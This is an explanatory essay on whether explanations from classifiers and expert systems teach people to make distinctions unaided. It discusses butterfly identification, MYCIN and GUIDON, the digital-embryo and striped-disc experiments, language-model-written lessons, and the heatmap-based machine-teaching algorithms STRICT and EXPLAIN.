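# Teaching people a recognition skill with a classifier's explanations

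## What it means to learn from a machine's explanation

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a text, to one of several categories. Classifiers are good at some distinctions that most people cannot make, such as telling two similar birds apart in a picture or recognizing disease in a scan. Explainable AI (XAI) methods give some account of what in the input led to the classifier's answer. Developers have mostly used these methods to inspect their own systems. A separate question is whether the same explanations can teach people to make the distinction later without the program.

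Experimenters have used two North American butterflies, the Monarch and the Viceroy, to test whether people learn from explanations. Both are orange, with black veins and white-spotted black borders. According to Journey North's *Identifying monarch lookalikes*, they look nearly identical except for one black line across the Viceroy's hindwing. Viceroys are also smaller, but size is hard to judge as a butterfly flies past. The Missouri Department of Conservation's *Viceroy* page adds a second mark, the single row of white spots in the Viceroy's black wing margins. The Alabama Butterfly Atlas' *Viceroy* (2020) identifies only the hindwing line as a reliable diagnostic marker.

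To build a classifier for this pair, a programmer collects photographs, and someone who knows butterflies labels each one with its species. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match most of these training labels, and can then sort new photographs. Nobody gives the program a rule about the hindwing line, so the finished classifier may depend on the line, the spots, the shade of orange, or something outside the insect. If most of the Monarchs in the training photographs sit on milkweed, the leaves predict the label, and the classifier may come to depend on them. A feature that goes with a category in the training data but does not define it is called a spurious cue.

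An explanation is an additional output meant to show why the classifier put a photograph in a particular category. It describes the classifier, and it describes butterflies only to the extent that the classifier relies on features that actually distinguish one kind from another.

### Forms of explanation

The table gives a made-up example of each common form, for a photograph that the classifier has assigned to Viceroy.

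| Form | What the learner sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | An overlay marking the regions that most affected the decision | A red patch over the hindwing |
| Example-based explanation | Similar items from the training data | Three training photographs of Viceroys in the same pose |
| Concept-based explanation | Features a person can understand, each marked as relevant or not | "Line across hindwing: relevant. Orange wings: not relevant." |
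| Counterfactual explanation | What would have to change for the classifier to choose another category | The same photograph without the line, which the classifier assigns to Monarch |
| Contrastive explanation | Why one answer is right rather than another specific answer | "Viceroy rather than Monarch, because a black line crosses the hindwing." |

The forms of explanation differ in how much they leave the learner to work out. A learner here is a person who sees the explanations and cannot yet make the distinction reliably. A heatmap gives only a location, so the learner still has to find the thin line inside the red patch and work out that its presence determines the answer. Similar photographs don't give even the location. The contrastive sentence gives the whole rule, but the learner has to know which wing is the hindwing.

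These forms vary between working systems. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) asked people to tell apart three species of wild bee that differ in the colour and fuzziness of the thorax and abdomen. The concept-based explanations were small image patches marked green for relevant or red for not relevant. The example-based explanations were the three most similar training photographs that the model had classified the same way.

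### Justification and lesson

Any of these forms can serve as a justification or a lesson. A justification supports one decision about one item, such as the classifier's decision to label this photograph a Viceroy. A lesson changes how the learner treats items she has not seen yet. The same red patch may do either, but a good justification is not necessarily a good lesson. A patch over a torn wing tip may accurately explain one decision but be no help with the next butterfly, whose wings are whole. A drawing of a Viceroy with the line inked in thickly would make a decent lesson, though it justifies no classifier's decision.

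A learner may learn only the answer, that a particular picture showed a Viceroy, which helps only if the same picture comes back. Learning where to look is more useful, because knowing that the hindwing matters narrows the search even if she doesn't yet know what to look for there. With a rule ("line means Viceroy"), she can sort new photographs and tell a friend how to do it. A rule based on a spurious cue is just as easy to apply and pass on, but it will consistently mislead her. From many examples, she may also develop a feel for the category and sort well without being able to say how.

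The learner may instead take away only trust in the machine. That trust won't help her once the machine is gone. While she is still using the machine, trust can lead to over-reliance, which means following the machine's answer when it is wrong.

### What users of a bird app wanted

People who consult a classifier may want only the answer. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they mocked up explanations for three real identifications, one correct and two wrong. The explanations were heatmaps, similar training examples, concepts with numerical weights, and prototypes, in which boxes link parts of the user's photograph to matching parts of training photographs.

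Fourteen of the 20 participants said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds on their own. Seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. Kim and colleagues suggest that people want to learn from Merlin because it has expertise that most people lack and would need time to gain. They would not expect the same for programs that automate tasks people find easy, such as recognising faces.

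The users also commented on which forms of explanation would teach. A common remark about the heatmaps was "It's just highlighting the bird". One participant thought that similar examples would not help a beginner tell apart birds that differ only subtly. Several found the concepts too general because the mock-ups used "white body" where birders talk about wingbars. Many liked prototypes best because they resemble how birders point out features to each other. One user worried that a convincing explanation for a misidentification would teach learners something false.

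All this is evidence only that participants wanted to learn from the explanations, because nobody took a bird identification test before or after seeing the mock-ups. The researchers also recruited through a birding forum, workplace chat groups and Twitter, which probably favours keen birders and people at ease with AI.

### Measuring what a learner has learned

A test of learning has three stages. In the pre-test, the learner sorts photographs without help, to measure what she already knows, since some people can already identify butterflies. During training, she sorts more photographs with explanations. In the unaided test, she sorts new photographs without seeing any predictions, explanations or feedback. The photographs must be new because otherwise she could answer correctly from memory without having learned the skill.

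Many studies of explanations cover only the middle stage. They report assisted accuracy, the share of answers a person gets right while the machine's help is on the screen. A learner can match the classifier's accuracy during this stage by copying its every answer.

Three experiments from 2026, on tasks other than classification, give an idea of how far assisted and unaided performance can part:

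- In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), an AI assistant improved scores while it was available and brought no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Across 97 participants, higher assisted scores went with lower unaided ones (a correlation of −0.307). Even after the unaided rounds, people who had had the assistant rated their own success higher than the baseline group did.
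- Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period of on-demand AI help. For those who asked for help, predictions based on the assisted period overestimated how well they did afterwards.
- In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people with AI help solved more of 12 practice problems than a control group. They then solved fewer test problems without it, and skipped more. Part of that gap may come from the exclusion rule, which removed weak solvers from the control group but missed those in the AI group who had submitted the AI's answers. A second experiment addressed this.

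None of the three studies tested a classifier's explanations, so they leave open whether people learn from them. They do show that scoring well with assistance is poor evidence that someone will score well without it.

Another common measure is simulatability, or how well a person can predict the classifier's output. Chiaburu and colleagues describe two versions. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the output and the explanation, and predicts what the output would be for an altered input. Both measure what the person knows about the classifier. Someone who has noticed that the butterfly classifier relies on the leaves could predict all its outputs, including its mistakes, without being able to tell a Viceroy from a Monarch. In forward simulation, the explanation may also reveal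 the output.

### Michie's criterion

The idea that a learning program should also improve the performance of people who study its results goes back to Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) summarises three criteria that Michie set out in 1988. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as written rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the training data.

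In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report for the US Army Research Institute, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) argued that much of experts' skill is intuitive and that they cannot put it into words. They also wanted software that could tutor experts in domains too complex for anyone to master unaided. They worked on chess endgames, where a computer can work out every position, so the right move is always known. A. J. Roycroft, a leading endgame scholar, studied the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight, and a later test showed that he had partly mastered it. For a harder ending, they asked 13 grandmasters to divide a long solution into phases of play. Three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly.

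Roycroft's case involved a learner and a test, but no one to compare him with. Three decades later, Muggleton and colleagues made such a comparison using students and an invented chemistry problem. Of 22 students who had only the examples, one worked out the rule. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7. After reading rules that a learning program had produced from the same examples, they averaged 5.24. A separate group of 21, who started with the rules, averaged 4.33.

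The comparison between the separate groups, 4.33 against 1.76, is safer because the first group had already taken one such test before its second. It probably still overstates the benefit of the rules a little, because the analysis left out the student who found the rule unaided and got full marks. With that student included, the average for self-study would be about 2.0. A more serious doubt is whether students could see the rules while answering. The paper's definition of comprehension requires people to answer "without further sight" of the rules, but its companion experiment showed the rules again on the page with the questions, and the chemistry experiment presented them in a similar way. If the rules stayed in view there too, the scores show that students could follow a rule in front of them, which is closer to assisted accuracy than to learning.

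Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the criterion into a subtraction:

```
T = A_explained − A_alone
```

Here T is the explanatory effect, on a given group of people, of what the machine learned from a set of training examples. A_explained is people's mean accuracy on new material after briefly studying an explanation drawn from what the machine learned. A_alone is their mean accuracy after studying the examples without one. The machine's theory is beneficial to that group if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative. In experiments with simple board games, explanations that were too complex left players worse off than those who had studied alone.

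*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) states the conditions more fully. The two mean scores must come from separate, randomly drawn groups of similar and sufficient size, and a positive difference counts only if an appropriate statistical test supports it. Transfer is this difference, a gain on the unaided test that is due to the earlier explanations. The paper's own trial found no advantage for explanations written by language models.

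### A worked example, and the controls a study needs

In this invented example, two groups of 100 people learn to tell Monarch butterflies from Viceroys. Both groups practise on the same photographs and see the correct answer after each attempt. One group also sees the classifier's prediction and a heatmap before answering.

| Group | Pre-test | During training | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| With prediction and heatmap | 60% | 80% | 67% |
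| Without | 60% | 64% | 67% |

The first group's assisted accuracy is 20 points above its pre-test score. Copying alone could produce that rise, because a learner who copies an always-correct classifier on half the photographs and scores her usual 60% on the rest reaches 80%. Transfer is zero, because both groups score 67% unaided after training. Without the second group, which gained the same seven points from practice and feedback, a researcher might well credit the first group's unaided gain to the heatmaps.

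Whether a study shows that people learned from explanations depends heavily on what its comparison group does. If that group practises without AI on the same photographs for the same time, the comparison controls for gains from familiarity with the task and losses from fatigue. It does not control for correctness feedback, which can teach people a category without any explanation, so a second control group gets only that feedback. Ai and colleagues included such a control in their game experiments. During training, every player saw which of two moves was right, and one group also read explanations.

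The third control group sees only the classifier's predictions. An accurate classifier's predictions work as an answer key with a few errors, so a learner may improve by studying them and ignoring the heatmap. The bee study had such a group, which saw only the predicted species. If learners who also see explanations score no higher than this group when tested unaided, any learning came from the predictions or from practice.

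All groups also need the same training items. In machine teaching, an algorithm chooses examples and feedback to teach a learner a known distinction quickly, and well-chosen examples may teach without any explanation. If the heatmap group sees clear, typical Viceroys and the other groups see a random selection, a difference in learning could come from either the heatmaps or the examples.

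## Explanations in words: diagnostic rules, expert notes and language models

In the chemistry experiment of Muggleton and colleagues, students read rules that a program had learned from examples. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University already had a program made of rules that its members had written with physicians. One member of the group tried to use the program to teach medical students.

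The program was MYCIN, which diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. The user answered questions about a patient, and MYCIN applied about 450 if–then rules to the answers. It counts as a classifier because it assigned each infection to one or more likely causes, though nobody had trained it on labelled cases. The user could type WHY at any question. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues say such a feature is useful because experts and non-experts are more likely to accept an advisory program that can explain its actions.

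### What a MYCIN rule leaves out

William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words meant in one of its simplest rules but couldn't see why the rule was correct. The rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under about seven. MYCIN did not contain the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and discolours the permanent teeth. Someone who knows this also knows when to break the rule, for example if tetracycline is the only drug that might save a child's life.

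Clancey published a study of such gaps in 1983 as "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System". Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of that article, works through a rule about meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Reworded slightly, the rule is:

```
IF    the patient has meningitis
      AND the evidence is only circumstantial (no organism from a culture)
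      AND the meningitis is bacterial
      AND the patient is taking corticosteroids
THEN  suspect E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2)
      or Pseudomonas aeruginosa
```

The numbers combine judgments of how likely an organism is and how much it matters to consider it when choosing a treatment, so they are not pure probabilities, although they look like them.

In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user typed WHY, and MYCIN replied that the information would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. A second WHY led from immunosuppression to steroids, and a third brought up the steroids rule itself. Each reply gave the goal that the information served and the rule connecting the two. Typing WHY again would never have produced an explanation of how steroids relate to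 *E. coli*.

The missing step is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN also did not record how findings and organisms group together, or even that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Steroids are one of several things that weaken a patient's defences, and the three bacteria are all gram-negative rods. Another MYCIN rule, stored as an unrelated entry, names the same three bacteria for patients with a low white blood cell count. A student who knows the groupings can see both rules as cases of one principle, that the body's own bacteria should be suspected when its defences are down.

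MYCIN's rules also didn't explain the order of its questions. The order of the clauses in the steroids rule made MYCIN check whether the patient had meningitis before checking whether the meningitis was bacterial, but the physician's reason for working from the general to the specific was not recorded. MYCIN tried rules that served the same goal in the order in which people had entered them, so a student who took its questioning as a model would learn an order with no medical basis. One consultation went from neurosurgery to crowded housing, then to alcoholism, hospital infection, throat and ear infections, removal of the spleen, and burns.

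When the researchers asked physicians to fill these gaps by justifying rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey suggests that experts stop thinking through the intermediate steps because these stay the same from one patient to the next. A novice may still need them. In another example, from Wallis and Shortliffe, a rule for prescribing carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside leaves out the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

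Adding the reasons for a rule raises the problem of where to stop. The explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue down to the theory of chemical bonds, but few students would want that much detail. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already understand, which is often a more general idea rather than a finer detail. For example, one MYCIN rule lists five ranges of protein level in the spinal fluid, with numbers in each range for bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The expert summarized it more simply: low protein suggests a viral infection, and high protein suggests one of the others. This summary rested on a still simpler idea, that an infection of the membranes stimulates protein production.

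A reason can help people learn even if it is false. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited that account, so it is a poor justification for the diagnosis, but it still works as a memory aid.

### GUIDON and NEOMYCIN

Clancey's teaching program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979, and he describes it in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*. The student played a consulting physician. GUIDON presented a patient's age, sex, race and laboratory reports, and the student asked for more information and proposed causes. The program compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's on the same case. A separate set of about 200 rules controlled teaching decisions, such as when to quiz the student or move on, and GUIDON kept a running estimate of which medical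 rules the student knew.

Clancey also gave a criterion for having learned MYCIN's methods. The student should seek the relevant data and draw appropriate conclusions when given new and difficult cases. This is close to the unaided test described earlier.

Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, reports a tutorial that he found pivotal. A student suggested that the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* might be causing an infection and, when GUIDON asked for evidence, gave the patient's age, 34. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence. Yet MYCIN had a rule that linked *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions, so it had reached no conclusion, and GUIDON would have rejected any justification the student offered. The student's guess was reasonable, and a student who believed GUIDON would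 have wrongly learned to disregard age.

GUIDON could not have done better with the rules as they stood. In the *Neisseria* rule, the patient's age is a medical clue. In a rule about alcoholics, the condition that the patient be over 17 only stops the program from asking whether a child drinks. MYCIN did not mark the difference between these two clauses about age.

Clancey and his colleagues therefore rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as a new program, NEOMYCIN. In 1980 they began to record interviews and classes with Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician known for good teaching. Much of Beckett's advice on how to reason contained no medical terms. He told students to ask general questions early and to consider both common causes and serious ones that may be rare. The researchers turned this advice into a procedure made up of general rules, such as pursuing unusual causes if there are any. They stored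 the medical facts separately, arranging diseases in a hierarchy with explicit links for causes and subtypes.

When NEOMYCIN considered bacterial meningitis, the general rule about unusual causes retrieved gram-negative rods from the store. The program then asked whether the patient was a compromised host before it asked about white blood cells, as a physician would. Its answers to WHY could now include a question's purpose in the diagnosis. NEOMYCIN also covered diseases that physicians might confuse with meningitis, which gave students competing diagnoses to tell apart. These changes dealt with order and grouping. The researchers gave less attention to why each rule holds, which Clancey called a "bottomless pit" of explanations.

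Clancey offers only slight evidence that such a strategy can be taught. He and his colleagues analysed the reasoning of Beckett's best student and found that it followed the procedure Beckett had taught in class, but the best student might have reasoned that way without the class. Clancey also noticed that, once he knew the procedure, he could ask sensible questions about cases for which he lacked the medical knowledge. Neither observation meets the criterion he had set for GUIDON, which was students' performance on new cases.

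Looking back in 1993, Clancey thought the idea of transferring knowledge from experts to students had been too simple. He would instead start by giving medical students MYCIN, along with cases that showed what it could do. He would then challenge them to find cases in the clinic on which it failed, and to explain why. Students would learn something about both medicine and the program's limits.

### Expert notes on invented objects

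MYCIN's physicians could name the things they asked about, such as steroids and white blood cells, but people who have learned to recognise something by eye may not have names for what they see. In *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, Hegdé and Bart (2018) used invented objects to test how well such people can explain their decisions to novices.

The objects were "digital embryos", computer-generated grey three-dimensional shapes that look vaguely biological. Hegdé and Bart made two categories, P and Q, each a set of similar shapes that varied along two statistical dimensions of overall form. They adjusted the difference between the categories so that nobody could sort the shapes without training but most people could eventually learn to.

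During training, learners saw three embryos at a time. The outer two were labelled P and Q, and the learner had to decide which category the middle one belonged to before seeing the correct answer. Nobody told the learners what to look for. They practised until, in three consecutive blocks of 40 trials, they could recognise about 80% of one category while mistaking no more than about 20% of the other for it. This took an average of 19 blocks, or about 760 trials, over about 16 days.

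The newly trained experts then sorted more embryos, without feedback, and wrote an explanation for each decision. Hegdé and Bart told them that a good explanation should let someone who had never seen the categories do the task from the text alone. The experts also rated their own explanations from 0 to 100.

Novices then sorted the same embryos, with the two labelled examples still in view. With no help, they performed at chance. With the experts' explanations, they did modestly but significantly better than chance. With only the experts' answers, they did better still, and adding the explanations to the answers did not improve performance further. When Hegdé and Bart attributed the same answers and explanations to other novices, performance fell to chance in every condition. The novices evidently relied more on the experts' authority than on the content of the explanations.

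These scores measure accuracy with the text's help, so they don't show whether the novices could later sort embryos without it. The groups were also very small, with thirteen people in the whole study and four novices in the main comparison.

The explanations varied widely in how much they helped. The table gives some of the examples that Hegdé and Bart selected.

| Expert's explanation | Expert's answer | Expert's own rating | Novices correct |
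|---|---|---|---|
| "Triangle at the end of the neck vein is shadowy for Q" | Right | 52 | 77.7% |
| "Shading on right side P's neck is not very sharp nor dark" | Right | 100 | 70.0% |
| "Shadow on right side of neck is dark for P and light for Q" | Right | 98 | 58.9% |
| "P has light and straight nerve tail" | Right | 93 | 0% |
| "Q has harsher shading than P" | Right | 100 | 0% |
| "P is smooth, dark and curvy" | Wrong | 84 | 0% |
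| "Shading is pretty mild, more similar to P than Q" | Wrong | 99 | 2.5% |

Hegdé and Bart conclude that explanations help much more when they point to one part of the object, such as the neck, than when they describe its general appearance. This is plausible, but their examples support it only weakly. Two of the three explanations they cite as describing general appearance defended a wrong answer, and a novice who follows even a good argument for a wrong answer will be wrong. The sentence about the nerve tail failed completely, although it names a particular part.

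Some of the helpful explanations also contradict each other. In one, P has a dark shadow on the neck. In another, which 67.7% of novices' answers agreed with, P has the lighter shading around the neck. Perhaps each expert was describing the particular embryos on the screen, in which case each explanation could fairly justify that expert's decision. But at least one of them must be misleading as a rule for sorting new embryos.

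Neither experts nor novices could tell in advance which explanations would help. The experts gave high ratings to explanations of their own mistakes. Novices rated nearly every sentence in these examples above 89 out of 100 for being understandable, including those that led them to no right answers. Across all trials, these ratings had almost no correlation (0.07) with novices' ratings of how well an explanation accounted for the decision. A developer would therefore learn very little about whether an explanation worked by asking users if it was clear. Novices also rated the same explanations higher when they believed that an expert had written them.

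### Categories with and without a usable rule

The embryo experts may have explained themselves badly because they lacked the vocabulary, or because no sentence could convey what they had learned. Psychologists who study category learning distinguish between these possibilities by constructing categories whose best rule they know exactly.

In a rule-based category, a person can state the best strategy as a simple logical rule, such as "large squares are A and small squares are B". The rule may combine features with words like "and". In an information-integration category, the learner has to combine two or more features that have no common unit into a single impression before making any decision. The best strategy is difficult or impossible to put into words. A verbal rule may still do better than chance, but not as well as the best strategy.

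Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, asked whether it helps to tell people the best strategy in advance. Their 58 participants, all undergraduates, sorted striped discs that differed in the width and slant of the stripes. If *x* is low for thick stripes and *y* is low for stripes that lean away from the vertical, the best strategies were:

```
Rule-based:                A if x < 75 and y < 75, otherwise B
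Information-integration:   A if y > x, otherwise B
```

The information-integration strategy is mathematically simpler than the other. One group was told in words that discs with thick and tilted lines were A, and another that discs whose lines were "more thick than tilted" were A. Each had a comparison group that received no strategy. Everyone sorted 600 discs and found out after each one whether the answer was right. The instructed groups also saw a reminder of their strategy after every mistake. The table shows accuracy in the last 50 trials.

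| Category type | Told the best strategy | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 81.6% | 65.1% |
| Information-integration | 79.9% | 80.0% |

The instruction improved performance by about 16 percentage points for the rule-based category but did not improve it for the information-integration category. Rosedahl and colleagues also fitted mathematical models to each person's answers to infer their strategy. By the last 100 trials, 13 of the 14 people who had heard the two-part rule used a rule of that type, compared with 3 of the 13 who had not. For the information-integration category, 12 of 15 instructed people and 14 of 16 uninstructed people were using the best type of strategy.

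Without instructions, people did much better on the information-integration category, which is hard to describe. Rosedahl and colleagues suspect that learners who search for a rule try single features first and seldom think of combining two. A sentence that states the rule spares them that search. People who learned the information-integration category did so through practice and feedback, with or without a sentence of instruction.

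The null result has some limits. The pandemic stopped the study well short of the planned 104 participants. For the 31 people in the information-integration groups, the data favour no difference over a difference by about four to one, but the confidence interval still allows a moderate effect in either direction. Accuracy in those groups rose by only about ten points over the session, which left little room to see an improvement. Rosedahl and colleagues answer that fewer than half of these people used the best type of strategy at the start, and the instructions did not raise that number. The experiment also had no separate unaided test, since all the scores come from trials with feedback.

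#### One learning system or two

The experiment tested a theory called COVIS, for "competition between verbal and implicit systems". According to COVIS, people have one system that tries out explicit rules and another that gradually, and without their awareness, links what they see to a response. Only the explicit system can use verbal instructions, so COVIS predicts that instructions will help with rule-based categories but not with information-integration ones.

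ALCOVE is a rival theory with only one system, in which people compare each new item with examples they remember and learn how much attention to give each feature. Instructions could help people learn faster how to divide their attention. Both strategies in the experiment required equal attention to width and slant, so Rosedahl and colleagues argue that ALCOVE must predict that instructions help equally with both. They accept that one experiment can't refute such a widely used theory.

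Simple rules can be easier to learn even without language. Macaques and capuchin monkeys, which do not put rules into words, learn simple rule-based categories faster than matching information-integration ones, as humans do. Pigeons and rats learn both at the same speed. Rosedahl and colleagues suggest that the monkeys' advantage comes from the ability to attend to one feature and ignore the rest.

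Another, more ordinary explanation of the result is that people have no scale on which to compare thickness with tilt, so they can't follow the instruction "more thick than tilted". Rosedahl and colleagues agree that this feels like comparing apples and oranges, but they count it in favour of COVIS, because under that theory logical reasoning should fail on comparisons like this. Someone who believes in a single system could reply that the sentence was merely uninformative, and that pictures of borderline discs might have supplied the missing scale. The dispute matters less for teaching than for psychology, because on either view a true and complete statement of the best strategy can be useless to a learner.

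Words may still help people learn other hard visual categories. Rosedahl and colleagues expect instructions to help more in real tasks, where a picture contains many irrelevant features and a learner needs to know where to look. They give the example of a radiologist examining specks of calcium in a mammogram. An expert judges whether the specks have unusual or varied shapes, which is difficult to describe. A novice can do better than chance by recommending further checks whenever there are five or more specks in a cubic centimetre. The researchers suggest that such a rule lets novices start quickly while they develop the harder skill through practice.

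### Explanations written by language models

Clancey's group spent years working out how to make MYCIN's rules useful to students. A language model can turn a rule into fluent prose in seconds, and in the trial mentioned earlier, Ai and colleagues tested whether such prose teaches people anything.

The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. One gate in the circuit was broken, which turned off a lightbulb. The learner could add power at a chosen point and see whether the bulb came back on, which would rule out some of the gates. The best first test is the one that splits the suspects most evenly, because it removes about half of them whatever happens. If *a* gates would remain suspects after one result and *b* after the other, the expected information from the test is:

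```
p = min(a, b) / (a + b)
information = −p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p)
```

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single suspect from the other seven yields only about 0.54. Each answer received a score based on this quantity, scaled from 0 for a test that gave no information to 1 for the best test available. The learner is choosing what to examine next rather than classifying, much like in the questioning strategy that Clancey wanted to teach. The strategy is easy to state, unlike the rule for the striped discs.

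A program first learned logical rules for the task from example circuits. Two language models that specialise in computer code translated those rules into English, and a third, more general model condensed the translations into one explanation. Three language models then scored the candidate explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The researchers read the top quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons. This human check was necessary because, for one lesson, other explanations with high scores made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure.

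Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and analysed 144 of them, after excluding six who took very long on each item. Of these, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 also read short explanations written by experts. Everyone saw visual feedback on the practice items. The groups with explanations also saw highlights in that feedback, so any advantage they had might have come partly from the highlights.

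Of the 15 new items in the test, five were about circuits, five about a blocked system of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same halving strategy works for all three, so someone who had understood it could apply it to the pipes and lists too.

The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41) in the planned analysis. Neither kind of explanation showed a reliable benefit across all learners by the measure of transfer defined earlier.

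Ai and colleagues then looked at subgroups. Among the 56 people who did well on their first trial, those with the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who had only practised. The language models' explanations gave no such advantage. The results for pipes and lists are less consistent. On lists, the experts' text helped people who had started well and spent longer reading. On pipes, it helped only on difficult items and among people who had started well and read quickly, and the difference from practice alone narrowly missed significance. With so many ways to divide the participants, some differences would probably appear by chance, so the subgroup results are little more than a reason to run another experiment.

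Ratings from the language models that acted as judges pointed to a different outcome. The judges rated the explanations from the full procedure above those that a single model wrote directly, and above the fill-in templates that researchers had written for earlier experiments with games and sorting. They marked the templates down for lacking context and depth, although people had learned from them.

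Ai and colleagues think length is the likely cause. The experts' explanations were brief and kept to the central rule, while the generated ones were well organised but wordy, and the scoring didn't penalise the extra reading. This agrees with the earlier game experiments, in which overly complex explanations did harm. It is still a guess, because the two sets differed in more than length and nobody tested a shortened version of the generated text. The generated explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which date from early 2025, and later models may well write better lessons. But a judge that rewards depth and detail would still be a poor test of whether they do, for the same reason that the embryo novices' ratings were.

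In this trial's circuit drawings, every gate had a number and every test point had a letter, so a learner who read about gate 4 could find it at once. A language model that teaches people to tell two embryos or butterflies apart must also get them to see the right mark, and "the shadow on the neck" is much easier to misread than "gate 4".

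## Heatmaps for butterflies, retinal scans and Chinese characters

A heatmap marks the relevant place on the picture itself, so a teacher doesn't have to describe something like a shadow on a neck in words. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) tested whether such marks help people learn. They taught crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to sort butterflies, retinal scans and handwritten Chinese characters, then tested them on new images without help.

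The teaching program EXPLAIN adds heatmaps to images and chooses which images a learner sees. Either feature could make people learn more. EXPLAIN extends an older machine-teaching program, STRICT, which chooses images but gives no explanations.

### A learner who holds one rule at a time

To choose useful images, a program needs some idea of how each one will affect the learner. *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2014) bases its STRICT algorithm on a simple model. The learner has a fixed stock of rules, or hypotheses, and holds one at a time. She sorts an image by her current rule and then finds out the right answer. She keeps the rule if it was right, and otherwise draws one at random from the stock, favouring rules that agree with the answers so far.

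Each hypothesis *h* gives an image *x* a score *h(x)*. The sign of the score is the category, for example +1 for Viceroy and −1 for Monarch, and its size is the confidence. If *y* is the right category, *h(x)y* is negative whenever the hypothesis is wrong. Each wrong answer multiplies the hypothesis's weight by:

```
P(y|h,x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·h(x)·y))
```

A right answer leaves the weight unchanged. A mistake reduces it by an amount that depends on α, which Mac Aodha and colleagues set to 0.5. With that setting, a confident mistake (*h(x)y* = −2) multiplies the weight by 0.27, and a hesitant one (*h(x)y* = −0.5) multiplies it by 0.44.

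Suppose a learner has only three rules in stock, all with a starting weight of 1, and sees a photograph of a Viceroy.

| Rule | *h(x)y* | New weight | Chance of drawing it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line across the hindwing means Viceroy | positive | 1 | 59% |
| Darker orange means Viceroy | −2 | 0.27 | 16% |
| Rounder wings mean Viceroy | −0.5 | 0.44 | 26% |

The percentages are rounded. The learner can still return to the rule about darker orange, although the photograph has just contradicted it. Earlier models assumed that people discard a contradicted rule for good, which means an infinite α. Singla and colleagues thought this assumption was unrealistic.

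STRICT looks for a short series of images that leaves little weight on rules with high error rates. Finding the shortest such series is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for large collections. STRICT therefore builds the series greedily, at each step adding the image that most reduces the remaining weighted error. Singla and colleagues proved that the resulting series is not much longer than necessary. The series tended to begin with easy images and move on to harder ones, although nobody had programmed that order.

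They tried STRICT on 1,600 crowd workers, who learned to recognise an invented insect, tell butterflies from moths, or pick out an endangered woodpecker. When tested on new images without feedback, workers taught with STRICT did significantly better on all three tasks than workers who had received no teaching. Their advantage over workers taught with randomly chosen images was less certain, with p = 0.05 for the insects and 0.07 for the woodpeckers.

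### How EXPLAIN makes a heatmap and picks an image

EXPLAIN uses class activation maps, a type of heatmap that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced for convolutional neural networks. These image classifiers pass a picture through layers of filters. Each filter in the last layer produces a coarse grid of numbers that shows where in the picture its pattern occurs. To score a category, the network adds up each filter's grid and multiplies the total by a weight that it has learned for that filter and category. A class activation map applies the same weights before adding up the grid:

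```
M_c(p) = Σ_k w_kc · f_k(p)          score of category c = Σ_p M_c(p)
```

Here *f_k(p)* is the response of filter *k* at position *p*, and *w_kc* is the filter's weight for category *c*. The map therefore shows how much each position in the picture adds to the category's score. If one filter responds to black lines and has a large weight for Viceroy, the map is bright wherever that filter detects a line.

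The same photograph produces a different map for each category. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the map for "dome" covers the rounded top of a building and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below. Mac Aodha and colleagues always used the map for the true category.

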